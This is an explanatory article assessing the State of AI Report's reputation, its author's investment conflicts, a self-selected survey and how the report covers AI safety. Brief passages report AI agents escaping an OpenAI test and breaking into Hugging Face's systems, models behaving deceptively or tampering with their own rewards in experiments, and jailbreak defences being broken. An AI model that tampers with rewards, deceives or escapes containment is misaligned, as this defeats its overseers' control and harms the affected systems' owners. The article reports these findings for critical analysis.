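# Reception and criticism of Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report

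## What the report is and who relies on it

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck that reviews the past year in artificial intelligence (AI). The venture investor Nathan Benaich has published it every year since 2018. His firm, Air Street Capital, which invests in AI companies, produces it. Recent editions cover research, industry, politics and safety, and include predictions for the next twelve months. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026.

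Journalists have mostly written favorably about recent editions, and sustained criticism is rare. The possible objections concern Benaich's investments, his treatment of AI safety and his grading of his own forecasts. How much they matter depends partly on who uses the report and for what.

### History and format

Benaich dates the first edition to 29 June 2018 in *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the publication's website. He wrote the first five editions, through 2022, with Ian Hogarth, also an investor. By October 2023, Hogarth was leading the UK government's AI safety taskforce, as Perrigo (2023) noted in the TIME article *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*. Since the 2022 edition, Benaich has been the sole named author, working with Air Street staff.

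He also hires outside help. For the 2026 edition, Air Street advertised for a research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September for a fixed fee of up to $3,000. The assistant would do research, build charts and slides, check facts and coordinate peer review. This suggests a fairly small operation for such a broad report, although the advertisement doesn't include the number of Air Street employees who also work on it.

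The first two editions appeared in June and all later ones in October. The early decks had sections on research, talent, industry, politics and predictions. Safety got its own section in 2022, and in 2025 Benaich added a survey of people who use AI. The 2025 deck ran to about 300 slides. Benaich publishes the report under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the material, including commercially, as long as they give credit.

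In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the launch essay for the latest edition, Benaich (2026) describes much of the work as "deciding what deserves your attention" and checking what the evidence supports. The edition's web page, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), covers robotics, drug trials, data-centre finance, US export controls and the contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also covers an incident in which AI agents escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few readers could check all of this themselves, so anyone who uses the report as a guide to the year is trusting Benaich's choice of material as well as his facts.

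### Attention, citation and reliance

The report's influence can mean attention, citation or reliance, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Attention is the easiest to find, since journalists cover the report, bloggers comment on it and people share it, but a report can get plenty of attention without anyone relying on it. Citation is narrower and requires an author to name the report as the source of a statement. Reliance means that someone's work or decision is based on the report, so a mistake in the report could lead to a mistake in that work or decision.

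Benaich bills the report as "the most widely read and trusted analysis of key developments in AI". Of the two descriptions, "trusted" is closer to a claim that people rely on the report, since "widely read" describes only attention. He gives no readership figures with this claim and does not compare his audience to those of other annual reviews.

Benaich also makes this claim on a reference page that Air Street addresses to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Air Street permits their developers to train on the site. One question on the page is "What is the best state of AI report?" Benaich answers with his own report, which he describes as "widely considered the most comprehensive and authoritative". A chatbot that recommends the report in similar words may only be repeating the publisher's opinion, so its answer would be poor evidence of the report's reputation.

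The main support for the claim is a list of 17 "selected citations and media references" in the State of AI Report's *About The State of AI*. Seven are from the Financial Times, three from Fortune, two from Bloomberg Opinion, and one each from The Economist, MIT Technology Review, Harvard Business Review, the podcast Hidden Forces and the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard. The Financial Times entries carry labels such as "AI policy and national strategy", which read more like topics than headlines. Readers cannot tell from these labels alone whether a journalist used one of the report's findings, interviewed Benaich or mentioned the deck in passing.

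*Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* is a prominent policy essay published by the Belfer Center in August 2020. In it, Graham Allison, a national security scholar, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argue that China could overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. They recommend the 2019 State of AI Report as an overview of the field in one of their 58 footnotes, attached to a sentence that explains what AI is. Their figures on Chinese patents, mobile payments and start-up funding come from other sources, and their argument does not depend on the report.

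The MIT Technology Review entry is weaker still. *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025* (JL, 2025) is a blog repost of an article by Will Heaven, who quotes Benaich as an investor. Benaich recalls doubting that anyone would pay for the products of Synthesia, a company that makes video avatars, and argues that hype at least draws money and talent into the field. The article is evidence that reporters seek Benaich's views, perhaps partly because of the State of AI Report, but the reposted text never mentions the report.

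Fortune gave the 2024 edition far more space. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, built the main item of his newsletter around the report and spoke to Benaich. He relayed its finding that rival models had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He also wrote that the cost of running models had fallen steeply, with GPT-4o's output priced 100 times lower per token (the unit of text that models process) than GPT-4's had been in March 2023. He then covered robotics and the report's forecasts. The report supplied the article's subject, its structure and much of its content, so the article depended on it more than the Belfer essay did.

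The last of the four, Nolan's *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (2025), is a newsletter that mentions the State of AI Report in only one paragraph, on how many American businesses pay for AI. Its main story covers research by Anthropic and two British institutes on corrupted training data.

State of AI Report staff also describe the report as "widely cited by academic researchers, policymakers, investors, and media organizations". Their list of selected citations includes no peer-reviewed papers or government documents, though such citations may well exist. The closest item to policy work is the Belfer essay.

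The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin is not on the list, but it is a clearer case of reliance. It based its digest of the year, *What happened with AI in 2025*, on the 2025 edition, and its lawyers took their "marquee technology milestones" from Air Street's selection. These included an experiment in which chess grandmasters learned new ideas from the program AlphaZero, and Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system that proposes and debates scientific hypotheses. If Benaich had chosen badly, the firm's readers would have received a poor picture of the year. The digest does not show whether any client acted on it.

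### Verdicts on the report

The best-known compliment to the report, that it is a "popular bellwether for the AI industry", appears in MIT Technology Review's *The State of AI* (2024), the programme entry for a talk Benaich gave at the magazine's conference in May 2024. Perrigo had published the same sentence, word for word, in TIME seven months earlier. Either the organisers copied it from TIME or both texts go back to a common source. Because the entry repeated an existing verdict to publicise Benaich's own session, it should not count as an independent assessment by MIT Technology Review.

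Kahn went further and called the report "magisterial", praising its "impressive array of data". The technology forum Slashdot reposted his opening paragraph as *OpenAI's Lead Over Other AI Companies Has Largely Vanished*, which drew 61 comments. Fudzilla's *OpenAI has lost ground to rivals* (2024), published a week after the Fortune article, follows Kahn's phrasing closely and even keeps his remark that the report "rightly" described one of OpenAI's models. A count of press mentions would include all three pieces, but only Kahn's shows signs that its author had read the report.

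The most considered praise comes from The Batch, the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI. *A Year of Contending Forces* called the 2024 edition a "well rounded snapshot" of the field, noted that it is written from an investor's point of view, and praised the authors' willingness to make clear predictions and review them a year later. *The Year AI Went Industrial* praised the 2025 edition for its detailed context and evidence, and for its consistent perspective from year to year. Few comparable reviews go back to 2018, so a newcomer would find that consistency hard to match. The article also mentioned that Benaich acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them.

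Some of the attention the report receives is sceptical. ArnoldIT's *A Positive State of AI* (2025), whose headline included the phrase "Hallucinating and Sloppy but Upbeat", made fun of the report's packaging, which included a blog post, a video, more than 300 slides and live survey results. This criticism is about tone.

### Whether reporters check what they repeat

Coverage gives readers more reason to trust a report only if the writers check some of its claims. Kahn did this for the claim that OpenAI's o1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, was very strong at some logical tasks and surprisingly weak at others. He agreed, and he had separate evidence from a study by six Apple researchers, which he described elsewhere in the same newsletter. They found that small changes of wording or added irrelevant details lowered the scores of language models, including o1. The rest of his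 article mostly relays the report's findings.

The Batch's article on the 2024 edition wrongly attributes the report to "investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth". Hogarth had not worked on it since 2022, and Perrigo had correctly called him a former co-author a year before the article. The error is small and does not affect the editors' summary of the contents, but they could have caught it by checking the credits. It suggests that at least part of the article came from memory or older coverage.

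A more serious example is the claim in Nolan's paragraph that paid AI adoption "among U.S. businesses" had risen from 5% in early 2023 to 43.8% in September 2025. The 43.8% figure comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, and describes Ramp's own customers, who may not resemble American businesses in general. In a spending report earlier that year, Ramp (2025) put adoption at 35.5% and pointed out that this was 4.4 times the US Census Bureau's figure, which works out at about 8%. The company explained that its data came from more than 30,000 businesses using its services, but still used "U.S. businesses" in the headline.

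Five weeks before Nolan's piece, Kahn (2025) reported in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, also published in Fortune, that AI use among firms with more than 250 employees had slipped from 13.5% to about 12% in a Census Bureau survey. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks, whereas Ramp looks for payments to AI suppliers. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for its office staff could count as an adopter for Ramp and still truthfully answer no to the Census Bureau. Neither number refutes the other, but a reader who sees Ramp's 43.8% without this background will probably think AI is more widespread than the evidence supports.

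Ramp generalised from its customers, and Benaich wrote that "44% of US businesses now pay for AI tools" without naming the sample. Nolan and *The Year AI Went Industrial* both credited Ramp but still presented the result as a fact about American companies. Benaich (2025) is more careful in *State of AI Report 2025*, a retrospective page on that edition, where the caption refers to adoption "in Ramp's customer base" and he warns that such groups have limits. By the time readers find this caveat, the press has already published the simpler version.

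The report includes a survey that 1,183 people answered between July and September 2025. Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* similarly applied the results to the whole workforce in its headline. The respondents had chosen to take part, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI are more likely than most to use it, a distortion statisticians call self-selection.

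One blogger, Dubach (2025), objected in *The State of AI Report 2025* to the line that "95% of professionals now use AI at work or home", which he called obviously untrue of professionals in general. He attributed the skew to a small, open survey and to Benaich's interests as a venture capitalist who backs AI companies, but he still thought Benaich's report was a good review of the year's research. Benaich has since accepted the point about the sample. On his retrospective page, he describes the respondents as highly educated and geographically concentrated, and states that the survey does not give an adoption rate for the population.

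## Does the author's investing bias the report?

Dubach's objection to the survey was part of a broader complaint that someone who invests in AI companies is badly placed to report on them. A conflict of interest is a stake that could sway an author's judgement, whether or not it does. Disclosure means telling readers about that stake. Investor bias is an actual slant in the content caused by the author's investments. Independence is freedom from people and interests that could influence the content. Whether an author discloses a conflict doesn't settle whether the report is slanted. Benaich admits he has conflicts of interest, but it is an open question whether they have changed what he publishes.

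### How the argument runs

Benaich makes money when certain AI companies do well, and he decides what goes into the report. Critics conclude from this that the content leans in those companies' favour.

Air Street Capital invests only in "AI-first" companies, meaning those whose customers would not use the product without the AI. Benaich is its only general partner, so he runs its funds, has to try to earn a return for their investors, and would normally take a share of the profits. Fortune (2020) reported that he was planning 20 to 25 investments averaging about $700,000 from a new fund, whose backers included the private equity firm Vitruvian Partners. Those investments would total less than $18 million, while Air Street's third fund is $232 million, so his conflict of interest has probably grown since the report's early editions.

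Benaich is equally open about the second fact. He signed the 2024 deck with Alex Chalmers, an Air Street employee, and they introduced it as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen".

Neither fact shows that the content is slanted, which a critic would need evidence from the report itself to show. Benaich also has reason to be fair. Air Street says it is best known for the report, which presumably helps it meet founders and investors, and it would lose that advantage if readers saw the report as an advertisement. His investing may also improve parts of the report, because he sees how some companies work before outsiders do.

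The evidence needed depends on which bias a critic suspects. If Benaich promotes companies he has invested in, comparing their coverage with that of similar companies he has no stake in should reveal it. If he makes AI in general look more successful than it is, his mistakes and omissions should tend to make the industry look better, whether or not they involve his portfolio.

### What critics have said

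Published criticism on this point is brief. Dubach wrote in October 2025 that the report "comes with a lot of bias" because of Benaich's job. His only example was the 95% survey figure, so his complaint was mainly about optimism towards AI in general, and he didn't name a company that Benaich had treated too kindly. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, in The Batch, mentioned "unspecified conflicts of interest" but didn't argue that they had affected the content. Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of how the report treats Air Street's companies.

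### Disclosure, reviewers and sponsors

Benaich does not appear to have replied to Dubach directly. He relies on standing statements, which he publishes whether or not anyone has complained.

The most relevant of these is slide 208 of the 2024 edition, near the end of the deck. There, a year before Dubach wrote, Benaich and Chalmers declared "a number of conflicts of interest" as investors or advisers in companies whose work they cite. They didn't name the companies, but they gave a link to Air Street's online portfolio. The Batch's word "unspecified" fits a slide like this, although a reader could find most of the names through the link.

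Air Street Capital's portfolio page sorts investments into three broad periods and gives no exact dates or stake sizes. One version describes six companies only as "Unannounced", with labels such as "Frontier evals" and "AI video", so readers cannot check whether the report covers them. Benaich could disclose his interest in a company when he writes about it, though start-ups often have good reasons to keep an investment quiet for a while.

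The position of the statement is a bigger weakness, because someone who sees one slide on LinkedIn will not see a statement that comes 150 slides later. People share parts of the report separately, as its licence allows, and Dubach noticed the 2025 edition because it was going around on LinkedIn.

Outside reviewers are another safeguard. Benaich and Chalmers thanked 12 people for their critical review of the 2024 edition. The launch essay for the next edition, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), lists 17, including the safety researcher Neel Nanda. Three people reviewed both editions. Specialists can catch technical errors and overstated results, but they are less likely to correct a biased selection of material, because they mostly see what Benaich included. Both lists omit the reviewers' employers and which slides each person read. According to Air Street Press' *2025 Year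 in Review*, people "debated, critiqued, and pressure-tested" the 2025 edition, but the article gives no example of a change that followed.

Benaich also calls the report independent, and says on his reference page for language models that it is "not sponsored by any AI vendor or lab". No lab can therefore threaten to withdraw sponsorship over an unflattering slide. But the report is not independent of the industry it covers, because Air Street produces it, and Air Street or Benaich himself has invested in AI vendors such as poolside, ElevenLabs and Black Forest Labs. A sponsor usually pays a fixed sum, whereas a shareholder, who gains more the better the company does, could have a stronger incentive to flatter it than a sponsored author would.

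Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) produces another annual review of the field, the AI Index. HAI gives readers access to the underlying data and asks the public for gifts. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the Index's mission as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted, broadly sourced data". HAI is a research institute, not a venture fund, so the Index avoids the particular conflict that comes with Benaich's job.

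The AI Index still has ties to business. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the team called the Index "an independent source of insights" and mentioned in the same sentence that it had briefed Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity. IBM sells AI products. A large gift from an AI company would raise much the same worry as a sponsor, so a full comparison would need a list of donors and the terms of their gifts. The Index's clearest advantage is that its publisher does not also choose which AI companies to invest in, as Benaich does at Air Street. Its public data also helps because outsiders can redraw a misleading chart, although the Index team still chooses what to measure.

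### Portfolio companies in the 2024 edition

The text of the 2024 deck names 14 companies from Air Street's portfolio page, across 17 of just over 200 slides. None of those slides has a written note about the investment by Benaich's firm. The count is a minimum because it leaves out unannounced portfolio companies and any that appear only as logos.

| Company | Slides | What the slides cover |
|---|---|---|
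| Adept | 116, 152 | Amazon's hiring of its team |
| Chroma | 33 | Research on dividing text for search |
| ElevenLabs | 121, 130, 132 | Lead in text-to-speech, voice actor programme, customer retention |
| Exscientia | 140 | Merger with Recursion |
| Graphcore | 95, 101 | Sale to SoftBank after weak demand for its chips |
| Lambda | 92 | Large cluster of Nvidia chips |
| poolside | 92 | Large cluster of Nvidia chips |
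| PolyAI | 134 | Fundraising and revenue growth |
| Profluent | 50 | AI-designed gene editors |
| Recursion | 51, 92, 140 | Drug-discovery benchmarks, computing power, merger |
| Stripe | 133 | Data on the revenue growth of AI companies |
| Synthesia | 131 | Growth in the use of its video avatars |
| Valence | 51 | Benchmarking platform for drug discovery |
| Wayve | 71, 123 | Self-driving models and fundraising |

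The portfolio page is newer than the deck, so some of these stakes could date from after October 2024, but at least eight are older. Air Street dates its investments in Adept, Exscientia, Graphcore, poolside, Recursion and Valence to between 2019 and 2022. MIT Technology Review's *Nathan Benaich*, a speaker biography older than the 2024 edition, adds Profluent and Synthesia. Parsers VC, an investor database, dates an investment in Wayve to March 2022, which would make nine. The page lists the other five among angel and early investments without individual dates. Some of the conflicts were also weak by October 2024. For example, SoftBank had already bought Graphcore, so praise for its chips could hardly have raised the price.

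Much of the report's coverage of portfolio companies is friendly. They appear on all five slides from 130 to 134. Benaich and Chalmers call ElevenLabs "the market leader" in text-to-speech and write that it has "much of the field to itself". Synthesia is the only company named on a slide about the fast growth of generative AI applications. On slide 134, Benaich and Chalmers forecast that PolyAI's revenue will triple within the year.

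Slide 133 is the best example of a possible bias towards the industry as a whole. It covers the 100 AI companies with the highest revenue among customers of Stripe, a payments company. Those that reached annual revenue of at least $30 million took 20 months on average, while comparable companies selling online software took 65. The comparison makes AI start-ups look like excellent investments, and Air Street raises money to invest in them. Stripe is also on Air Street's portfolio page. Because the analysis covers only the most successful companies, it cannot show how likely a new start-up is to do as well. Benaich says so in *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), an archive page for the edition, but not on the slide.

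Other slides reflect badly on his investments. He and Chalmers describe Graphcore as "struggling" and write that its hardware was "often not a logical choice" for generative AI. On slide 89, they calculate that the $6 billion invested in Nvidia's start-up challengers since 2016 had grown to $31 billion, but would have grown to $120 billion in Nvidia shares. That comparison is unflattering to venture investors. They are also sceptical about specialised databases for AI, a market in which Chroma competes, and note that many highly valued AI start-ups have no clear route to profit.

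The report also covers rivals of the portfolio companies. Profluent has a full slide, but so does EvolutionaryScale, a rival protein-model company that is not on the portfolio page. The slide on self-driving companies covers Waymo in more detail than Wayve, and the one on speech recognition has more about AssemblyAI's technology than about PolyAI's. These comparisons are evidence against crude favouritism, but they don't rule out a subtler kind, because nobody has compared all the portfolio companies with rivals of similar size and achievement.

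Benaich had no known stake in Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generation models, when the deck came out. Benaich and Chalmers cite one of the company's models on slide 22 and write on slide 128 that the company had quickly begun to challenge Midjourney on quality. Neither slide mentions a stake. Air Street Press includes the company among its new investments for 2025, and Founder Lodge, a database of start-up funding, dates that round to 2 December 2025, almost 14 months after the deck's release.

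The example also shows why counting the portfolio companies in the report cannot prove bias. Benaich wrote favourably about Black Forest Labs before he invested in it. If he tends to cover companies that impress him and later buys shares in some of them, his investments will appear often in the report even if owning the shares never affects a slide. Air Street says its research informs its investing, which fits this explanation. Readers would still be getting one investor's view of what matters, but his financial interest would not be the reason those companies appear often.

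### Disclosure beside the passage

Profluent is a better case of missing disclosure. Benaich had already invested in the company when he and Chalmers reported in the 2024 edition that its AI-designed gene editors had worked in human cells for the first time. In the 2025 launch essay, Air Street Press praised Profluent's protein model ProGen3 as a route to new medicines. Neither the report nor the essay mentioned the stake, and Air Street put more money into the company in 2025. The scientific claims may be correct, but a reader deciding how much to trust the praise would want to know about the investment.

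Benaich is more open about his investments in the 2026 launch essay. He calls Profluent "my portfolio company" and writes that he sees progress in robotics through his investments in Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey. He then reports results from two of them. Wayve's GAIA-4 turns recorded drives into simulations that respond to an AI driver's steering and braking. Robot arms using Odyssey-3 learned tasks from tens of hours of demonstrations. He notes some limitations, including that other road users in GAIA-4 only follow their recorded paths, and says that Odyssey ran the experiments itself. Before either result, he gives one from Skild, a robotics company not on the portfolio page.

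He did not disclose his investment in the drug developer Enveda, although the essay mentions that the company's treatment for eczema and asthma is entering a mid-stage clinical trial. He therefore disclosed his investment in five of the six portfolio companies he named. In the 2025 essay, he named one portfolio company and did not disclose that he had invested in it. This is progress, but he presents the investments more as a source of insight than as a reason for caution. The progress is also limited to the essays, which are much shorter than the decks. A brief note on each relevant slide would inform people who never read the essay, and the 2024 deck would have needed only 17 notes.

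### The practitioner survey

The results of the survey that Dubach criticised could be misleading even if Benaich had no investments. On 13 October 2025, Dubach withdrew his complaint about the small sample, since about 1,200 respondents is enough even for a national poll. He still objected to self-selection, but said the size of its effect was unclear.

He was right on both counts. If the 1,183 respondents had been a random sample of professionals, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would have been about 1.2 percentage points for a result of 95%. But that margin only accounts for chance in who gets sampled, not for bias from people choosing whether to respond.

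Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of professionals use AI and that the survey reaches 10,000 of them, 6,000 users and 4,000 non-users. If 1% of non-users respond and users are 12.7 times as likely to respond, the survey gets 40 non-users and about 760 users, so 95% of its respondents use AI. If true usage were 80%, users would need to be only 4.75 times as likely to respond to produce the same result. These usage rates are hypothetical, and the real one cannot be determined from the survey. Inviting more people in the same way would shrink the margin of error but would not reduce the distortion.

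The way Air Street recruits respondents could plausibly distort the survey results a great deal. It has put an invitation to the survey at the top of its portfolio page, and Air Street Press asked readers of the 2025 launch essay to contribute their experience. People who see these invitations are already reading about AI. The essay appeared after the first round had closed, so Air Street may have found the original respondents differently. But it called them "AI practitioners", so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them use AI.

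The same caution applies to the other results. In the survey, 76% of respondents paid for AI with their own money and 92% said it had made them more productive. People who found AI useless had less reason to take part, and those who did were judging their own productivity. Benaich accepts that the survey was not a controlled experiment on productivity.

None of this shows that his investments caused the skew, since a university running an open survey about AI would have the same problem. His interests are more likely to affect how he presents the result, because a high adoption figure helps someone who persuades investors to back AI companies. He also left out whose customers the Ramp figure described, which made adoption look higher. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, especially as Ramp had used the same wording, but both simplifications made the industry look better. In July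 2026, Benaich was still giving the 95% figure on his page for language models without a warning about self-selection.

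## Is the safety coverage selective?

As a venture investor, Benaich has an obvious reason to play down the dangers of AI, but skewed coverage would mislead readers whatever his motive. He could give safety too little space, leave out important risks, or make risks seem smaller or larger than they are.

No safety researcher or AI ethics writer appears to have published a sustained critique of the report on any of these points, so the charge of selectivity can only be judged from the text of the editions. People who worry about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) might find the report dismissive, while those who worry about discrimination or surveillance might think it spends too long on speculative disasters.

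### How much space safety gets

In the 2021 edition, the last without a safety section, Benaich and Hogarth put five slides titled "AI Safety" under politics. They reported that fewer than 100 people at seven leading organisations worked on alignment, the problem of giving powerful AI systems goals that suit humanity. They also covered a survey in which 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety prioritised more. The report gained a separate safety section in 2022, which grew in each of the next two editions.

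| Edition | Safety slides | All slides | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 (in the politics section) | 188 | 2.7% |
| 2022 | 12 | 114 | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 17 | 163 | 10.4% |
| 2024 | 29 | 212 | 13.7% |

These counts exclude section title pages. *Vibe shifts*, an Air Street Press essay from the weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, claimed that the 2024 edition had the "longest ever section on safety-related research", and the counts support this. Seven of the 29 slides cover training methods and the reliability of answers, and some of those would have fitted equally well in the research section. Even without all seven, the remaining 22 slides outnumber those in the whole 2023 section.

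But the growth in the safety section came almost entirely from research slides, which rose from six in 2022 to nine in 2023 and about 23 in 2024. Slides on catastrophic risk and the debate about it fell from six in 2023 to two in 2024, and those two were mostly about how AI companies had behaved. Someone who read only the 2024 edition would have learned a lot about how researchers attack and inspect models, but little about why some of them fear a catastrophe.

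Nobody has established what share of an annual review safety should get, so a 13.7% share is neither clearly fair nor clearly unfair. Safety became more prominent in the decks' opening summaries. It had one line in 2022, when research and industry had five each, and by 2024 all four subjects had three lines each.

### Which risks the report covers

Benaich and Chalmers introduced the 2024 safety section as covering "catastrophic risks that highly-capable future AI systems could pose". Their glossary defined AI safety more broadly, as work on risks ranging from "minor to catastrophic". The 2022 glossary had mentioned only catastrophic risks.

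The section's last slide is broader still. Its title raises the question of whether "we" are "too focused on the wrong harms", and the slide cites a Google DeepMind study which found that most misuse of generative AI takes little technical skill. The examples are a fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, a faked recording that led to a harassment campaign against a teacher in Baltimore, and sexual deepfakes of South Korean students. All three are serious, but the study is about which kinds of misuse are most common, and a rare kind could still do far more damage.

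The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts writes for governments, is a useful comparison for judging the State of AI Report's choice of safety topics. Its 2026 edition covers eight areas of risk, and the 2024 State of AI Report includes material on all eight.

| Risk | Coverage in the 2024 State of AI Report |
|---|---|
| Fraud and fake content | Safety section, slide 203 |
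| Influence and manipulation | Politics section, slide 172 |
| Cyberattacks | Safety section, slide 182 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Safety section, slides 201 and 202, on biology |
| Unreliable systems | Safety section, slides 192 and 194 |
| Loss of control | Safety section, slides 185 and 196, on experiments |
| Effects on jobs | Politics section, slide 171 |
| Effects on human autonomy | Safety section, slide 188, on models that flatter users |

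The coverage is good for a deck that came out more than a year before the yardstick, although some of it is thin. The slides on loss of control describe experiments in which models behaved deceptively or tampered with their own rewards, but they don't explain how such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe or how likely experts think that is. The 2023 deck at least summarised the argument that AI systems pursuing goals on their own might try to manipulate people and gain power.

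An ethics writer would complain instead that none of the 29 safety slides in the 2024 edition has discrimination or surveillance as its main subject. The 2021 edition had a slide on American agencies' use of facial recognition, and its politics section opened with Timnit Gebru's departure from Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. In the 2023 edition, Air Street Capital (2023) relayed the view of Gebru's research institute that existential risk distracts from present harms such as worker exploitation, and asked whether existential risk had "stolen the spotlight from ethics".

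The section covers the Arup fraud, which was not a catastrophe. If Benaich and Chalmers meant to include only catastrophes, which would explain the omission, they didn't apply that definition consistently.

Where a topic appears also affects how readers see it. The 2024 edition puts military AI under politics, with one slide on the contracts and valuations of defence start-ups and the next on how well Western drones have worked in Ukraine. Neither slide discusses the danger of weapons that select their own targets.

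### How the 2024 edition framed the debate

In the 2024 summary, Benaich and Chalmers announced a "vibe-shift from safety to acceleration". They wrote that companies that had once warned of human extinction now needed to sell more of their products. The slide on this contrasts "2023: AI is dangerous" with "2024: Plz use my app". On the edition's web page, Benaich added that discussion of existential risk had "cooled off", especially after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

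Much of this is criticism of the companies. It would be worrying if they stopped warning people because the warnings became bad for business. But the wording also makes the safety concerns themselves look a little silly. The slide's title calls the earlier mood "safetyism", a dismissive word for excessive caution, and the joke about apps leaves out whether the warnings were correct.

The debate may not have cooled as much as Benaich suggested. On the same web page, he wrote that California's proposed AI regulation had "fuelled a civil war in the community". Air Street later traced that kind of proposal to "intense x-risk [existential risk] impulses", so at least part of the argument had moved from open letters to legislation. Benaich and Chalmers gave telling examples of companies changing their behaviour, but a few companies are weak evidence that the whole debate had cooled.

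At least one of their exaggerations made AI look less safe rather than safer. The same summary states that "every proposed jailbreaking 'fix' has failed", where jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The relevant slide makes a similarly broad claim but names only one defence that people had broken.

Benaich and Hogarth had sounded more worried in 2022, when they called AI safety "extremely neglected" and quoted Alan Turing's expectation that machines would eventually take control. One of their forecasts referred to "the risk we are facing by letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety". In the 2023 deck, Air Street advised readers to take the whole safety section "with a grain of salt" because experts disagreed about the risks. One slide covered senior researchers who were alarmed, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and another covered sceptics such as Yann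 LeCun.

In *State of AI Report 2023*, Benaich (2023) attributed Hogarth's absence to his government role. Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times in April 2023 for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and his departure may well have contributed to the change of tone, but the decks don't show who wrote which safety slides. Some of the supporting staff also changed, and by late 2023 sceptics were publicly answering such warnings, so a fair review had to cover their responses.

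The earlier coverage was not neutral either. In a 2022 chart comparing money for safety with money for making AI more capable, Benaich and Hogarth counted all of Anthropic's fundraising as safety money, although the company also builds large models. Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic, as they disclosed near the end of the deck. Counting all of the fundraising as safety money made safety look better funded than it was, though the chart still showed it far behind.

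### The defence in "Vibe shifts"

Air Street defended its account of the debate in *Vibe shifts*, whose full title ends with "is AI still an existential risk?" The essay gives several reasons why people had become calmer, some about the evidence of danger and others about money and politics.

Air Street considered Britain's safety institute world-leading, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were submitting their most powerful models to it or its American counterpart before release. Air Street concluded that anyone who didn't "want to bomb GPU clusters", the banks of chips that run AI, should be "reasonably happy". Air Street's joke leaves out people who simply wanted binding rules.

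The 2024 deck itself gave grounds for concern. Benaich and Chalmers described the international commitments as "high-level and non-binding" and noted that the British institute's tests depended on the companies' goodwill. In the launch essay, Air Street Press (2024) also pointed out that the US executive order on AI could disappear "at the stroke of a pen". The progress Air Street had praised was real, but much of it didn't last. A year later, Air Street Press reported that the international network of safety institutes had "collapsed" and that Washington no longer attended its meetings.

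Air Street next said that AI labs, which had once hired few safety researchers, were publishing "mountains" of safety research. This shows effort, but it doesn't show that safety work is keeping up with the models. In the 2025 launch essay, Air Street Press called safety budgets "anemic" and estimated that the 11 major American safety organisations would together spend $133 million that year, less than the leading labs "burn in a day". That would put the labs' spending above $48 billion a year, but Air Street didn't specify which labs or costs it included. The comparison also appears to leave out the labs' own safety teams, so it doesn't contradict the claim that labs were publishing a lot of safety research. It does suggest that outsiders had little money to check the labs' work.

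Air Street also argued that many of the alarming results came from "highly-convoluted attacks" that would be hard to reproduce in the real world. The 2024 deck has a good example, in which Anthropic tested whether models would tamper with their own rewards. The worst behaviour was rare enough to be a fair reason not to panic, occurring in 45 of 32,768 trials (about one in 730) even though the researchers had tried to encourage it.

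However, researchers often create artificial conditions to find out whether a failure is possible before it happens by accident. Even a rare failure can happen often when people use a system millions of times, although the rate in ordinary use could be much lower than in the experiment. And some of the attacks were not convoluted. Benaich and Chalmers had quoted the UK's AI Safety Institute, which found that leading models complied with harmful requests "under relatively simple attacks".

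On biological weapons, Air Street wrote that the risk "currently remains more hypothetical than real". The deck supports this fairly well. A study by the research organisation RAND Corporation found that language models did not meaningfully change the risk of an attack compared with ordinary internet access. In an OpenAI study, access to GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.41.

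Those results applied to the models of the time. OpenAI had already rated its newer model, o1, a "medium" biological risk, the first of its models to get that rating, though it found that o1 was still poor at coming up with ideas. Benaich and Chalmers also included researchers' warnings about specialised tools for designing proteins, which studies of chatbots don't cover. Air Street's claim needed the word "currently", because a few studies of one generation of models can't show that the next will be safe.

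Air Street similarly doubted AI agents, which it considered too "brittle" for the most sophisticated malicious uses. This view was still reasonable when the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. Benaich's own 2026 edition shows that the view was soon out of date.

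The remaining reasons are that companies needed revenue, disliked regulation that could hurt them, and expected a Trump administration with little interest in safety. Air Street was fair to safety advocates when it rejected the theory that AI companies promote fear to get rules that would crush their smaller rivals. Its reason was that the big companies had opposed California's bill or worked to weaken it.

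These reasons explain why companies talked less about existential risk, but they are not evidence of how large the risk is. Air Street came close to conceding this when it wrote that "the narrative doesn't determine reality", but it also called the episode a reminder that "powerful memes can collide with reality". If a company stops warning about a danger because it needs customers, the public may even be worse off, since it hears less about the problem. The essay plausibly explains why the debate cooled, but it is much weaker as an answer to the question in its title.

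### How the coverage changed in 2025 and 2026

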